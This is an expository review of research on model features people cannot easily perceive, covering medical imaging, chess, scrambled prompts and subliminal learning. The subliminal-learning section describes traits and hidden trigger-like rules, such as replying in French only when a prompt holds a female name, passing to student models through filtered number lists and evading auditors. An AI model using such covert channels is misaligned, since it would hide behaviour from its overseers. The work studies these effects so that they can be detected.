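| Chest CT scans, same collection | 0.96 |
| Chest CT scans, different collections | 0.87–0.90 |
| Mammograms | 0.84 |
| Body mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Recorded diseases alone | 0.57–0.61 |
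| Chest X-rays with bone-density features removed | 0.94–0.96 |

The researchers also tried to locate the cue in the image. They filtered out coarse or fine detail, lowered the resolution, covered parts of the image and trained networks on small patches. The networks could still predict race across all anatomical regions and levels of detail, so these attempts did not isolate a cue. The paper defines race as a social, political and legal construct, which gives little reason to expect a single anatomical cue.

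Their tests count against any single obvious proxy being the whole explanation, but they don't exclude a large pool of weak ones. If the cues were independent and normally distributed, it would take about 45 of them, each as good as the proxies that scored 0.61, to reach 0.97. Such a pool would also explain why the signal seems to be everywhere. Each cue might have an ordinary name, such as rib shape or tissue density, even though nobody could add them all up at a glance.

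The paper states that clinical experts cannot easily identify race from these images, but it lists no experiment in which radiologists tried. Radiologists also have no routine reason to practise this. On this evidence, the cue is imperceptible in ordinary reading, but it is unclear whether training would change that.

An auditor could nevertheless detect that a network's internal activity contains information about race. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to find disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer on its internal activity to predict race. This layer, in effect a probe, scored 0.86. The probe works because race is a familiar concept with labelled examples, even though the cue that reveals race in the scans remains unknown. It does not show that the network used race when it diagnosed patients. The main concern in the paper is that if a model did misdiagnose patients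 because of their race, radiologists could not tell from the scans alone.

### Eyes and chess

Photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye, show how such a cue can become readable. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* cites a 2018 finding by Poplin and colleagues that networks can predict a person's sex, age, smoking status and blood pressure from these photographs. At the time, eye doctors knew of no way to tell sex from them.

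In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) then looked for markers that people could name. They studied visualisations of what a network responded to, listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes, and tested them on photographs from other collections. Five were confirmed, including longer and more branched blood vessels in male eyes. They also taught the markers to ophthalmologists, who had been guessing at chance level and improved markedly. The network may also rely on other cues, so the markers may not cover everything it learned. The improvement does show that experts who can't see a signal at first may still be able to learn to see it.

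Chess lets researchers test some of the best human learners. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for directions that separated its chosen lines of play from weaker ones. They kept the directions that seemed new compared with human games and that another network could learn from examples.

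Four top grandmasters first solved positions chosen to illustrate these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's own moves in such positions, and finally solved new ones. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves after the study phase, though with so few players, chance or practice could explain part of the gain. The players learned from examples rather than definitions, so the result suggests that people can learn a concept before anyone has a good word for it. However, the researchers discarded any concept the second network could not learn, which probably removed the ones hardest for people.

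### Signals that come from the method

A signal may be hard to describe because it is not a property of the object. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the usual division into signal and noise leaves out artifacts, which can be useful for prediction but arise from the interaction between the data and the method that processes them. For example, a lens flare shows a viewer where the light source is, although the streak was not in the scene. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine, which predicted the forest perfectly but was not a feature of it.

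The Gibbs phenomenon in mathematics is a cleaner case. When a sudden step is approximated by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots the top of the step by about 9% of the step's height. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but not lower. The overshoot shows very well where the step is but gives the wrong height, so whether to use it depends on which of the two is in question.

Buckner suggests that deep networks could produce artifacts of this kind in their later layers, and that some useful non-robust features might be among them, though he doesn't conclude that they are. Some birds see colours that people cannot, and a patch of plumage that looks dull to a person may be what attracts a mate. So people's inability to see a feature is no evidence that it is unreal. Buckner's argument conflates non-robust features with incomprehensible ones. The formal definition distinguishes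 the two, so his argument applies only to features that people cannot make sense of.

Buckner proposes to sort the cases by tracing where a feature comes from, checking whether quite different methods also find it, and testing whether intervening on it has the expected effect. The first approach has already worked for images produced by neural networks, where engineers traced a checkerboard pattern to the step size of one operation and could then reduce the pattern. Intervention matters more for a science such as protein folding, where he speculates that networks may rely on patterns spread over the whole molecule. If chemists could use such a pattern to produce a chosen fold, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is not an artifact.

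Such checks have given mixed results for race in medical scans. Models that predicted race from X-rays were almost as accurate at a different hospital. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks given ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalise well. The paper attributes the race predictions to shortcuts through confounders, which are other characteristics that differ between racial groups. This finding does not settle the X-ray case, because X-rays may contain different cues, but it does make a single hidden marker of race less plausible.

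Artifacts can be useful to science once their origin is known. A photographer who understands lens flares can use one to work out the position of the sun, while someone who doesn't may mistake the flare for an object. Explaining an artifact's origin also gives people a way to describe it, so it is no longer a candidate for an untranslatable feature.

### What a failure to learn would have to look like

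| Case | Category on present evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations of a few brightness steps | Imperceptible | People do not notice them, though their choices shift slightly |
| Fooling images made of blobs and lines | Mostly unnamed | People see colours and shapes but cannot single out the network's label |
| Newly generated static-like images | Imperceptible | Untrained people perform at chance |
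| Metamers from late layers | Imperceptible | People see only noise, and the cause may be what the model ignores |
| Race in X-rays | Imperceptible | The cue may be a sum of many ordinary ones |
| Sex in retinal photographs | Formerly imperceptible, now partly named | Experts learned markers that researchers derived from a network |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Unnamed | Grandmasters appear to have learned them from examples |

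No case in the table shows a feature that cannot be translated into human concepts. The static-like images and the metamers come closest, but they show only that people could not interpret them at first sight. People would have failed the same test with the retinal photographs before anyone had studied them.

To show convincingly that people cannot learn a feature, researchers would need one that the model demonstrably uses, meaning that changing it changes the model's answer. They would have to enlarge or recolour the signal until people could see it clearly. They would then train people for weeks, with feedback, and test them on new inputs whose colours and shapes gave no help.

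The same people would also have to succeed at a comparable task, such as sorting digits by the odd combination of strokes that Szegedy's network responded to. If they learned that but not the feature in question, the training method would be a less likely explanation for the failure. The test must also be large enough to detect slight learning. Distinguishing a true success rate of 55% from the 50% expected by guessing takes about 780 independent answers by the usual statistical standards.

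Even if people failed to learn a feature from examples, a description of it might still work. Nobody could learn to judge average brightness to three decimal places by eye, but anyone with a light meter can measure it. An exact description may also be too long to use. The formula of Kumano and colleagues describes a perturbation as a weighted blend of all the training pictures, which for CIFAR-10 would mean 50,000 terms. Researchers would therefore have to say beforehand how long a description may be, which tools people may use, and how well they must perform with it. Under a strict limit, a list of 45 weak cues to race could count as untranslatable even if every cue had a name.

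## Experiments on language models with text whose signal people cannot read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker cannot change a token by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel's brightness, so almost any change to a text is visible. Researchers therefore ask whether people can tell how a visible string affects the model. They have found that models extract useful information from scrambled sentences that look like gibberish and can pick up a preference from lists of numbers that look random.

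### Prompts written by a search program

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) tested two small language models on factual questions, such as which continent a place belongs to. Some prompts were ordinary phrases written by people, such as "belongs to the continent of". Others were strings of five tokens that a program had found by searching for any that made the model answer training examples correctly. One of the program's prompts for continents was "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough".

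The smaller model was right 29.5% of the time with human prompts and 43.4% with the program's prompts. The larger model was right 28.8% and 46.1% of the time, respectively. The two kinds of prompt also activated largely different units. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. Kervadec and colleagues tentatively suggest that only natural language engages a truly linguistic part of the network. They don't claim to know why the program's prompts work better.

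The comparison favours the program because it fitted its prompts to examples with known answers. A prompt could score well only by making common answers more likely, and the word "Antarctica" in a prompt about continents suggests that something like this may have happened. The higher accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the strings have a meaning people miss.

### Scrambled text that models can still use

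Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether strings that people cannot read can carry the content of a specific sentence. They shuffled the words of an ordinary sentence and inserted exclamation marks. A program then changed the string one token at a time, keeping the version that made two small models most likely to reconstruct the original sentence.

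One original sentence says that Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and a seastar with 14 arms. The scrambled version still contains all three numbers and the words "starfish", "seastar" and "arms", but they are out of order and mixed with fragments of computer code and unrelated words such as "algebra" and "dinner".

The researchers gave models such strings along with a question in plain English. One task used facts about invented entities, so that models couldn't answer from memory. The other used 100 fairly easy arithmetic problems. The control was the search's starting point, shuffled text with exclamation marks. The table shows the average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4o, that were not used in the search.

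| Task | Original text | Shuffled text | Text found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Arithmetic problems | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The strings carry information that several separately trained models can use. The arithmetic result is better evidence of this, because a model could score points on the first task just by copying a keyword that survived in the string.

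Duan and colleagues suggest that models filter out the noise, pick out the keywords and work out how they fit together. When they removed one token at a time, words from the original sentence generally had the largest effect on the model's final-layer activity. The activity for the scrambled text also became more like that for the original as the model processed the question. When they excluded the original words from the search, the resulting strings worked much worse.

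This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The shuffled control also starts from the original words, and a model reading it would have to filter and reorder them in the same way. Keywords therefore can't explain why accuracy was 26 or 27 points higher on the text found by the search. The search might have put the words in a more helpful order, or added tokens that indicate how the words belong together. The experiments don't show which of these happened, if either.

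The two models used in the search averaged only 31% on the arithmetic problems when given the strings, against 54% for the other five models. They were weaker at arithmetic in general, but they also did worse relative to their scores on the original text. If the strings were a private code of these two models, they should have read them best. The results fit better with a general skill at deciphering messy text, which people also have.

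We don't know how well people can read the strings. Duan and colleagues call them incomprehensible to humans, but their main experiments tested only models. A patient reader given the three numbers, the starfish and a plain question might well solve Carly's problem. A fair test would give people the same strings and questions without a time limit, again with the shuffled text as a control.

Models can also learn from scrambled instructions. The researchers scrambled the instructions in 1,000 pairs of instructions and good answers, leaving the answers in plain English. They trained three models on these pairs and compared them with models trained on the unscrambled pairs. A judging model preferred the scrambled-text models' replies 49.7% of the time on average, so the two groups' replies were about equally good.

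However, much of this learning must come from the plain answers. On another set of tests, Llama-3-8B scored 55.7% after training with ordinary instructions, 54.7% with scrambled ones and 51.6% with none. The much larger Llama-3-70B scored 76.0%, 74.8% and 63.1%. Its wider gap between scrambled instructions and none is better evidence that it learned something from the scrambled text.

Models also did better on scrambled arithmetic problems after training on other scrambled problems, averaging 31.8%, compared with 20.6% for models trained on ordinary ones. People might improve with practice too, as ophthalmologists did with photographs of the retina.

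### Lists of numbers that carry a preference

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait of a teacher model from teacher-generated data that has no visible relation to the trait. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats in a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers and separators. They then train the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and ask the student to name its favourite animal.

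Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, which mentioned cats in 9.5% of its answers before training and in up to 39.0% afterwards. Comparing answers before and after training can mislead, though, because training on any numbers may change a model's answers. In one setup, mentions of wolves fell from 8.9% to 1.0% even though the teacher favored wolves. A better control is a second student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

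Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, used such controls to test whether skills can also pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. They trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer 11,000 general instructions and removed anything related to counting letters or spelling. Training on these answers raised a student's letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on answers to the same instructions from the model without letter-counting training, scored 26.6%. In a variant that changed only some of the layers, the student reached 59.8%.

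The letter-counting skill did not pass to a model from another developer. When Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron on their Qwen teacher's answers, it counted letters correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%. Cloud's team had already found that a preference for owls passed between models derived from the same base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

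They also tried an arbitrary function, produced by a small random network with 420 parameters, that turns four integers into four others. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs, and those of a student trained on unrelated text explained 38%. A linear formula fitted directly to the task explained 27%. But this student had learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each position, after filtering, and someone reading the text would not see those probabilities. A student trained only on the text learned the answer format but explained none of the variation.

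Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its students, which trained on number lists and the teacher's probabilities for the next token, answered 23.5% of such prompts in French and never did so for prompts with male names or no names. A student trained on the numbers alone also learned the rule, but it needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0%. An auditor who never tested a prompt with a female name would have missed this behavior.

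### Why shared starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises it as showing that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher. A simplified version of the theorem shows how this can happen with data unrelated to the trait.

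Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\Delta_T$ to them. For an input $x$, let $J_x$ be the matrix that records how each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs on $x$ then differ from the student's by about $J_x\Delta_T$. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

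$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J_x^\top J_x\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J_x\Delta_T\rVert^2\ \ge 0.$$

The result can't be negative, whatever $x$ is. Even if $x$ is a list of numbers and $\Delta_T$ produces a preference for owls, the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, neither towards nor away from it. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because their outputs then differ mainly for reasons unrelated to the trait.

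The calculation gives the direction in which the student moves but not how far, so it doesn't predict whether the student will name owls. It also assumes that the teacher's trait came from a change in its weights. In the usual procedure, the trait comes from a system prompt, and the teacher's weights are the same as the student's.

### What in the numbers carries the trait

One explanation is that some tokens are entangled. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final internal activity by that token's output vector. These vectors overlap, as features in superposition do, because there are far more of them than dimensions. The larger model in the 2023 prompt study, for example, had 50,265 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. If the vectors for "owl" and "087" overlap, an instruction that makes "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Amir Zur and colleagues proposed that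 training a student to write "087" more often also makes it favour owls.

The explanation is harder to apply to models such as Qwen that split a number into several tokens, because "087" then has no vector of its own. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) measured several possible kinds of link between animals and numbers in models without training them further. It cautions that such measurements can't identify the cause of what happens in training.

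Simon Schrodi and colleagues instead located the signal at particular positions in the lists. Teachers that love cats and teachers that love owls would write the same next token almost everywhere, but at a few places one would write a 4 and the other a 6. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), leaving these "divergence tokens" out of the training mostly removes the effect. This is good evidence about where the signal is, but it doesn't explain why a student that copies an unusual 4 should start to like cats.

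*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction to love cats affects the teacher much as steering would, by adding a fixed direction to its internal activity. The student can imitate the teacher's numbers by learning to add a similar direction, which also affects its answers about animals. Unlike the theorem, this explanation covers teachers that have only been given a prompt. Students in the experiments always learned the direction, even when their stated preferences didn't change, so asking a student about its favourite animal can miss a change inside it.

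A single steering direction probably doesn't explain everything that students learn. Dubiński and colleagues found the best steering direction they could for the arbitrary function, and on ordinary test inputs it explained about as much of the variation as their student did (39% and 38%). When they added 0.5 to each input, steering explained only 11%, while the student still explained 29%.

All these explanations fit a signal specific to one model better than they fit a general fact about numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes furthest and treats the teacher as essentially a random network when it turns a preference into numbers. A student could decode those numbers only if it had similar random structure, which would explain why it needs the same starting weights as the teacher. According to the paper, this would also explain why shuffling the numbers destroys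 the signal.

The signal can also be much simpler, such as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number. They then built artificial lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies, so the order carried no information. For three small Pythia models, students acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference from these lists as from the teacher's own. For OLMo, another family of models, the range was 5% to 36%. In earlier experiments, shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. The signal evidently depends on order more in some models than in others.

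People can measure how often each number appears. Suppose a teacher model writes a certain number in 1.5% of its answers instead of the usual 1%. Nobody would notice this in a single answer, but in 10,000 answers the number would appear about 150 times instead of 100, a difference of five standard deviations. An auditor who counted could see that something was odd, but couldn't tell from the counts that it was related to owls.

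### The dispute over adapters

Developers often fine-tune a model with a LoRA adapter, a small addition to weights that otherwise stay fixed. A weight matrix $W_0$ becomes

$$W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $\alpha$ scales the change, and the rank $r$ limits how many independent directions it has. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers and a rank-8 adapter only about 65,500.

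In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artifact of such adapters. They varied the adapters' rank and counted how often a Qwen student named the teacher's favourite animal.

| Animal | Untrained model | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 10.6% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 71.9% | 6.5% |
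| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 21.4% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

As rank increases, the effect rises and then falls for every animal, peaking at different ranks. The paper reports that the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning and that there was almost no effect in Llama 3.1 at any rank.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. Students trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, under a prompt that called them ChatGPT, named wolves in up to 97.9% of their answers under the same prompt. Under Qwen's default prompt, the same students did so 0.9% of the time. In students trained under the default prompt instead, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, while switching it on everywhere except there removed the effect. The prompt thus works rather like a trigger, and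 an auditor who tested the student under a different prompt could easily miss the trait.

The evidence that context matters is convincing. The claim about adapters is weaker because the paper lists a single learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) and 10,000 examples. Adapters of different ranks may need different settings, and full fine-tuning might need more data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples.

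Other experiments show that adapters aren't necessary for transfer. *Subliminal Steering* (April 2026) had already reported transfer with full fine-tuning, though its teacher's trait came from a steering direction instead of a prompt. In October, Tang and colleagues obtained transfer with number lists and full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a model less than a fortieth the size of Nief's Qwen. These results refute the strong claim in the title, but they don't show that full fine-tuning transfers traits as easily as adapters do.

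The same study challenges the idea that teacher and student must share a starting point. It trained many students with different settings and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. The table also shows how much the probability of naming that animal typically rose among the students that passed this test.

| Teacher and student | Share that beat every control | Median rise among those |
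|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia to OLMo, or the reverse | 14% | 2.5 points |

Sharing a starting point therefore helps transfer a great deal but isn't required. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a condition under which transfer should happen but doesn't rule it out elsewhere. When an earlier experiment found no transfer between two models, as with Nemotron, the effect may have been too small to detect. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged their command of language, so ordinary training might produce less transfer.

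The dispute remains unresolved for closed models. Cloud's team found the most consistent effects in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service changes the weights. If it uses adapters, the results could depend on the adapters' rank, which customers can't see. If it changes all the weights, the results count strongly against Nief's claim. Outsiders could still test whether context matters in these models by training a model under one system prompt and questioning it under another.

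### How the text experiments compare with the image experiments

| | Faint signals in photographs | Scrambled sentences | Number lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signal predicts | The correct label of ordinary photographs | The content of the original sentence | Which trait the teacher had |
| Which models share it | Many separately trained networks | Models from several developers | Mainly models with the same starting weights |
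| What people miss | The change itself | Possibly the meaning, though the main experiments had no human readers | The connection with the trait |

In the 2019 experiments on mislabelled-looking images, a new network learned something true of real cats and dogs. In subliminal learning, by contrast, a student model that picks up a preference for owls from numbers learns only about the model that generated them. This is similar to Wallace's distillation, in which one network learned another's memorised answers. Subliminal learning also relies on shared starting weights, which makes it similar to Nakkiran's attacks, which fooled one network but not others of the same design.

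Scrambled sentences are closer to the image case in how widely models share the signal. But that signal consists partly of ordinary words, whereas the perturbation in photographs looks like noise. If models rely mostly on keywords, the closest image result is the finding by Springer and colleagues that fragile features are often pieces of familiar patterns.

Whether these signals count as non-robust depends on which changes to a text count as small, and text has no obvious equivalent of a faint change in an image's brightness. Reordering a list of numbers hardly changes how random it looks. If an adversary may do this, the signal in GPT-4.1 nano is mostly non-robust, because shuffling removes most of it. A large part of the signal in the Pythia models would survive, because shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears.

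The cases also differ in what people fail to read. In the number lists, the numbers have no familiar meaning, but the trait they transmit usually does, such as "loves owls". *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites work that recovered a teacher's trait from its training data by optimising a prompt. Such a description may only approximate what the student learns. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, and the wolf students in Nief's experiments often named the wolverine.

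The arbitrary function is a better candidate for something people can't put into words, because no short phrase describes it. But anyone with the 420 numbers could write the function down exactly and calculate its outputs.

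## Arguments over whether language models form concepts people lack

In the experiments with number lists, researchers chose the trait the teacher passed on, so they knew what to test for in the student. Nobody chooses most of the features a language model forms in ordinary training. Some of these features may be concepts that people lack, but both sides of that dispute have little direct evidence and rely mostly on general arguments.

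An argument can be good support for unnamed features, which people could still learn, and no support at all for untranslatable ones.

### Reasons to expect human concepts

The simplest argument for expecting language models to share human concepts is that they learn to predict text people wrote, and tracking the concepts those people used improves the predictions. Developers then adjust the models with human instructions and ratings. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that models may use distinctions people have no concept for, but they accept that this kind of training should produce a large overlap with human concepts.

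Even if a language model's concepts largely overlap with people's, the model may also have features that people lack. Text contains regularities that its writers never noticed, and training rewards a model for using any that help it predict, whether or not people have a name for them, just as it rewards image models for using fragile features in photographs. Suppose that insurance contracts tend to combine long clauses, few commas and a certain pattern of numbered lists. A model might merge these cues into one feature that helps it predict the next word, even though people have names only for the separate cues.

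The argument is also weaker when training rewards something other than predicting human text. Pierucci and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which Lee, Cho and Kiela further trained agents that could already communicate in human language, rewarding them for completing a task. The agents' language drifted away from ordinary usage but remained useful to them. But a private code may still express concepts people already have, as it would if two agents used "lamp lamp nine" to mean a red circle.

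John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reason that does not depend on human text. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not what each hair is doing, because the effects of the hairs get lost in noise before they reach the mouse. Other animals and machines that deal with cats would need much the same summary. Written out, the argument has four premises:

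1. Small summaries are enough to predict most of what one part of the world does to distant parts.
2. Most learning systems have to predict similar things, so similar summaries are useful to them.
3. The useful summaries form a roughly discrete set, with few cases in between.
4. People and trained models are both learning systems of this kind.

If all four hold, people and models should form many of the same concepts, and people should be able to learn most of the ones they don't yet have.

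To make this exact, Wentworth proposes that natural abstractions depend on redundant information, which an observer could recover from many separate parts of a system. The speed of a turning gear is redundant because an observer could measure it from any small patch of the gear, but the motion of a single atom is not redundant. One formal test treats the parts as random variables and repeatedly redraws them one at a time, given the current values of the others. Any information about the original values that remains after many rounds must have been present in more than one part.

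However, quantities that are not human concepts can be redundant too. The gear's temperature is also redundant, and so is its speed multiplied by its temperature, which people have little use for. A model that tracked only this product would rely on redundant information without having the concept of speed or of temperature. The argument therefore depends heavily on its third premise to exclude such mixtures.

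Wentworth has also accepted the criticisms that his theorems hold in infinite limits, although real learners are finite, and that they don't explain how a network would encode an abstraction. An auditor who knew from theory that a model had the concept of deception would therefore still not know where to look for it. *Natural abstractions*, an online overview of the research programme, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on these problems.

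Separately trained image networks often contain similar units and circuits. But Chughtai, Chan and Nanda reported in 2023 that networks of the same design, trained on the same mathematical task with the data in the same order, can learn different representations.

The hypothesis allows for concepts that people don't have yet but could learn. Someone who has never seen snow, for example, can learn the concept from a few examples. The main exception is a summary too large for a human brain, such as the DNA sequence that trees of one species share. If the hypothesis is right, a model could have many features that people haven't named, but hardly any that can't be translated into human concepts for reasons other than size.

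### How similar models become as they improve

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the related Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as models improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model processes images and another processes text.

To test whether two models represent things similarly, researchers give them matching items, such as photographs and their captions, and compare the resulting internal activity. A global measure compares the similarities among all the items in one model with those in the other. A local measure finds each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in each model and calculates the share that appears on both lists.

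Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can get higher scores by chance. Suppose two unrelated models represent each of $n$ items with $d_x$ and $d_y$ independent numbers of variance one. The sum of the squared covariances between the two sets, on which many global measures depend, then averages

$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

instead of zero, so wider models look more alike. For neighbour lists, the overlap expected by chance is only $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, that is about 1%.

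Depth adds a second bias because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model give 768 pairs of layers, any of which could match well by chance.

To correct for both biases, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which photograph and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They took the score $\tau$ that about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed and rescaled the real score $s$ to

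$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

If $\tau$ is 0.25, a raw score of 0.30 shrinks to 0.07, while a perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
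| Linear CKA | Similarities among all items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The whole arrangement of items, after fitting one model's to the other's | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are close together | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The models increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. They conclude that the global trend largely disappears, though a correlation of 0.45 does not rule out a weaker one. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) likewise observe in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the Platonic hypothesis claims the strongest kind of agreement, but its evidence, neighbour overlap, shows only a weak kind.

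Shuffling can show that two models' representations are more similar than chance would predict, but not which features make them similar. Both models might group certain photographs and captions because they involve dogs, or because the dogs are mostly in gardens. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related philosophical objection that, without a criterion for what a representation is about, proponents of the Platonic hypothesis risk mistaking a spurious correlation for a genuine representation.

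Agreement between models also does not imply that people can understand what the models agree on. Gröger's team did not include people in its comparisons, and a concept that all models had and all people lacked would still produce matching neighbour lists. Dujmović and colleagues had earlier tested fooling images on which networks agreed with each other far more often than people agreed with the networks. Convergence could still help auditors, because a description worked out for one model might also fit others.

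### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, conjectured that as models get stronger, they first become easier to interpret and later become harder. Evan Hubinger described the conjecture in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), and Olah called the description pretty accurate.

The curve starts with simple models such as linear regression, which are easy to understand. Somewhat larger models are harder, and Olah thinks this is because they lack the capacity to represent the full concepts they need and represent confused versions instead. Stronger models have clearer concepts, which makes them easier to understand. Around human-level performance, models start to become harder to understand again, because their concepts stay clear but become increasingly alien.

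Olah's evidence that models become easier to interpret as they approach human performance was his experience with image classifiers, such as finding InceptionV1 easier to read than the weaker AlexNet. His claim that they become harder to interpret once they surpass people is a conjecture. It assumes that a model needs different concepts to outperform people, when it might instead apply the same ones faster or more accurately. A pocket calculator, for example, outperforms people at long division without using any concept they lack.

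The conjecture is also milder than the word "alien" suggests. When a commenter asked about the Go program AlphaGo Zero, Olah guessed that it must have abstractions that human players lack, but he hoped that people could understand them with effort. In his view, the downward slope means that understanding takes more and more work. Grandmasters appear to have learned concepts from AlphaZero's moves, which is consistent with this view. If Olah is right, models will have features that people have not yet named but could learn to understand. Hubinger thought that readability might not fall at all if AI systems helped people read the models.

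In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan questioned the rising part too. When researchers search widely for the images that most activate a unit, the results can look bizarre, which suggests they don't really know what the unit represents. He added that even familiar concepts can be hard to find inside a system, since people understand one another's concepts but neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring.

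### Human concepts in a chess model

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts at different depths of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The model has 18 layers and 270 million weights. It reads a chess position as a string of characters and plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead.

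Lomasov and colleagues trained probes for six chess concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are well-protected squares for a knight deep in enemy territory. The best probes were about 80–85% accurate in layers 2 to 5. By layer 15, accuracy was mostly 50–65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. They conclude that the model's representations become more alien as they become more useful for winning.

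The drop is fairly consistent across concepts and types of probe, but it has a more ordinary explanation. The last layers have to produce a move, and once the model has used a knight outpost to choose one, it may no longer need to represent the outpost. If it represents "good move" instead, that is also a human concept. The probes show that six familiar concepts became harder to detect, but they don't identify any unfamiliar concept that replaced them.

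High probe accuracy in the early layers is also weak evidence that the model has the concepts. Those layers are close to the raw position, so a probe might compute centre control from the squares the pieces occupy. A probe trained directly on the board would have tested this, but Lomasov and colleagues do not report one. They also did not alter the model's activity to see whether its moves changed.

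Low accuracy can also result from the probe. The most flexible of the three types took in the activity for the whole position, including the part the simpler probes used, so in principle it could have done at least as well as logistic regression. But on knight outposts it was only 62.3% accurate, compared with 79.6% for logistic regression and 83.6% for the best type.

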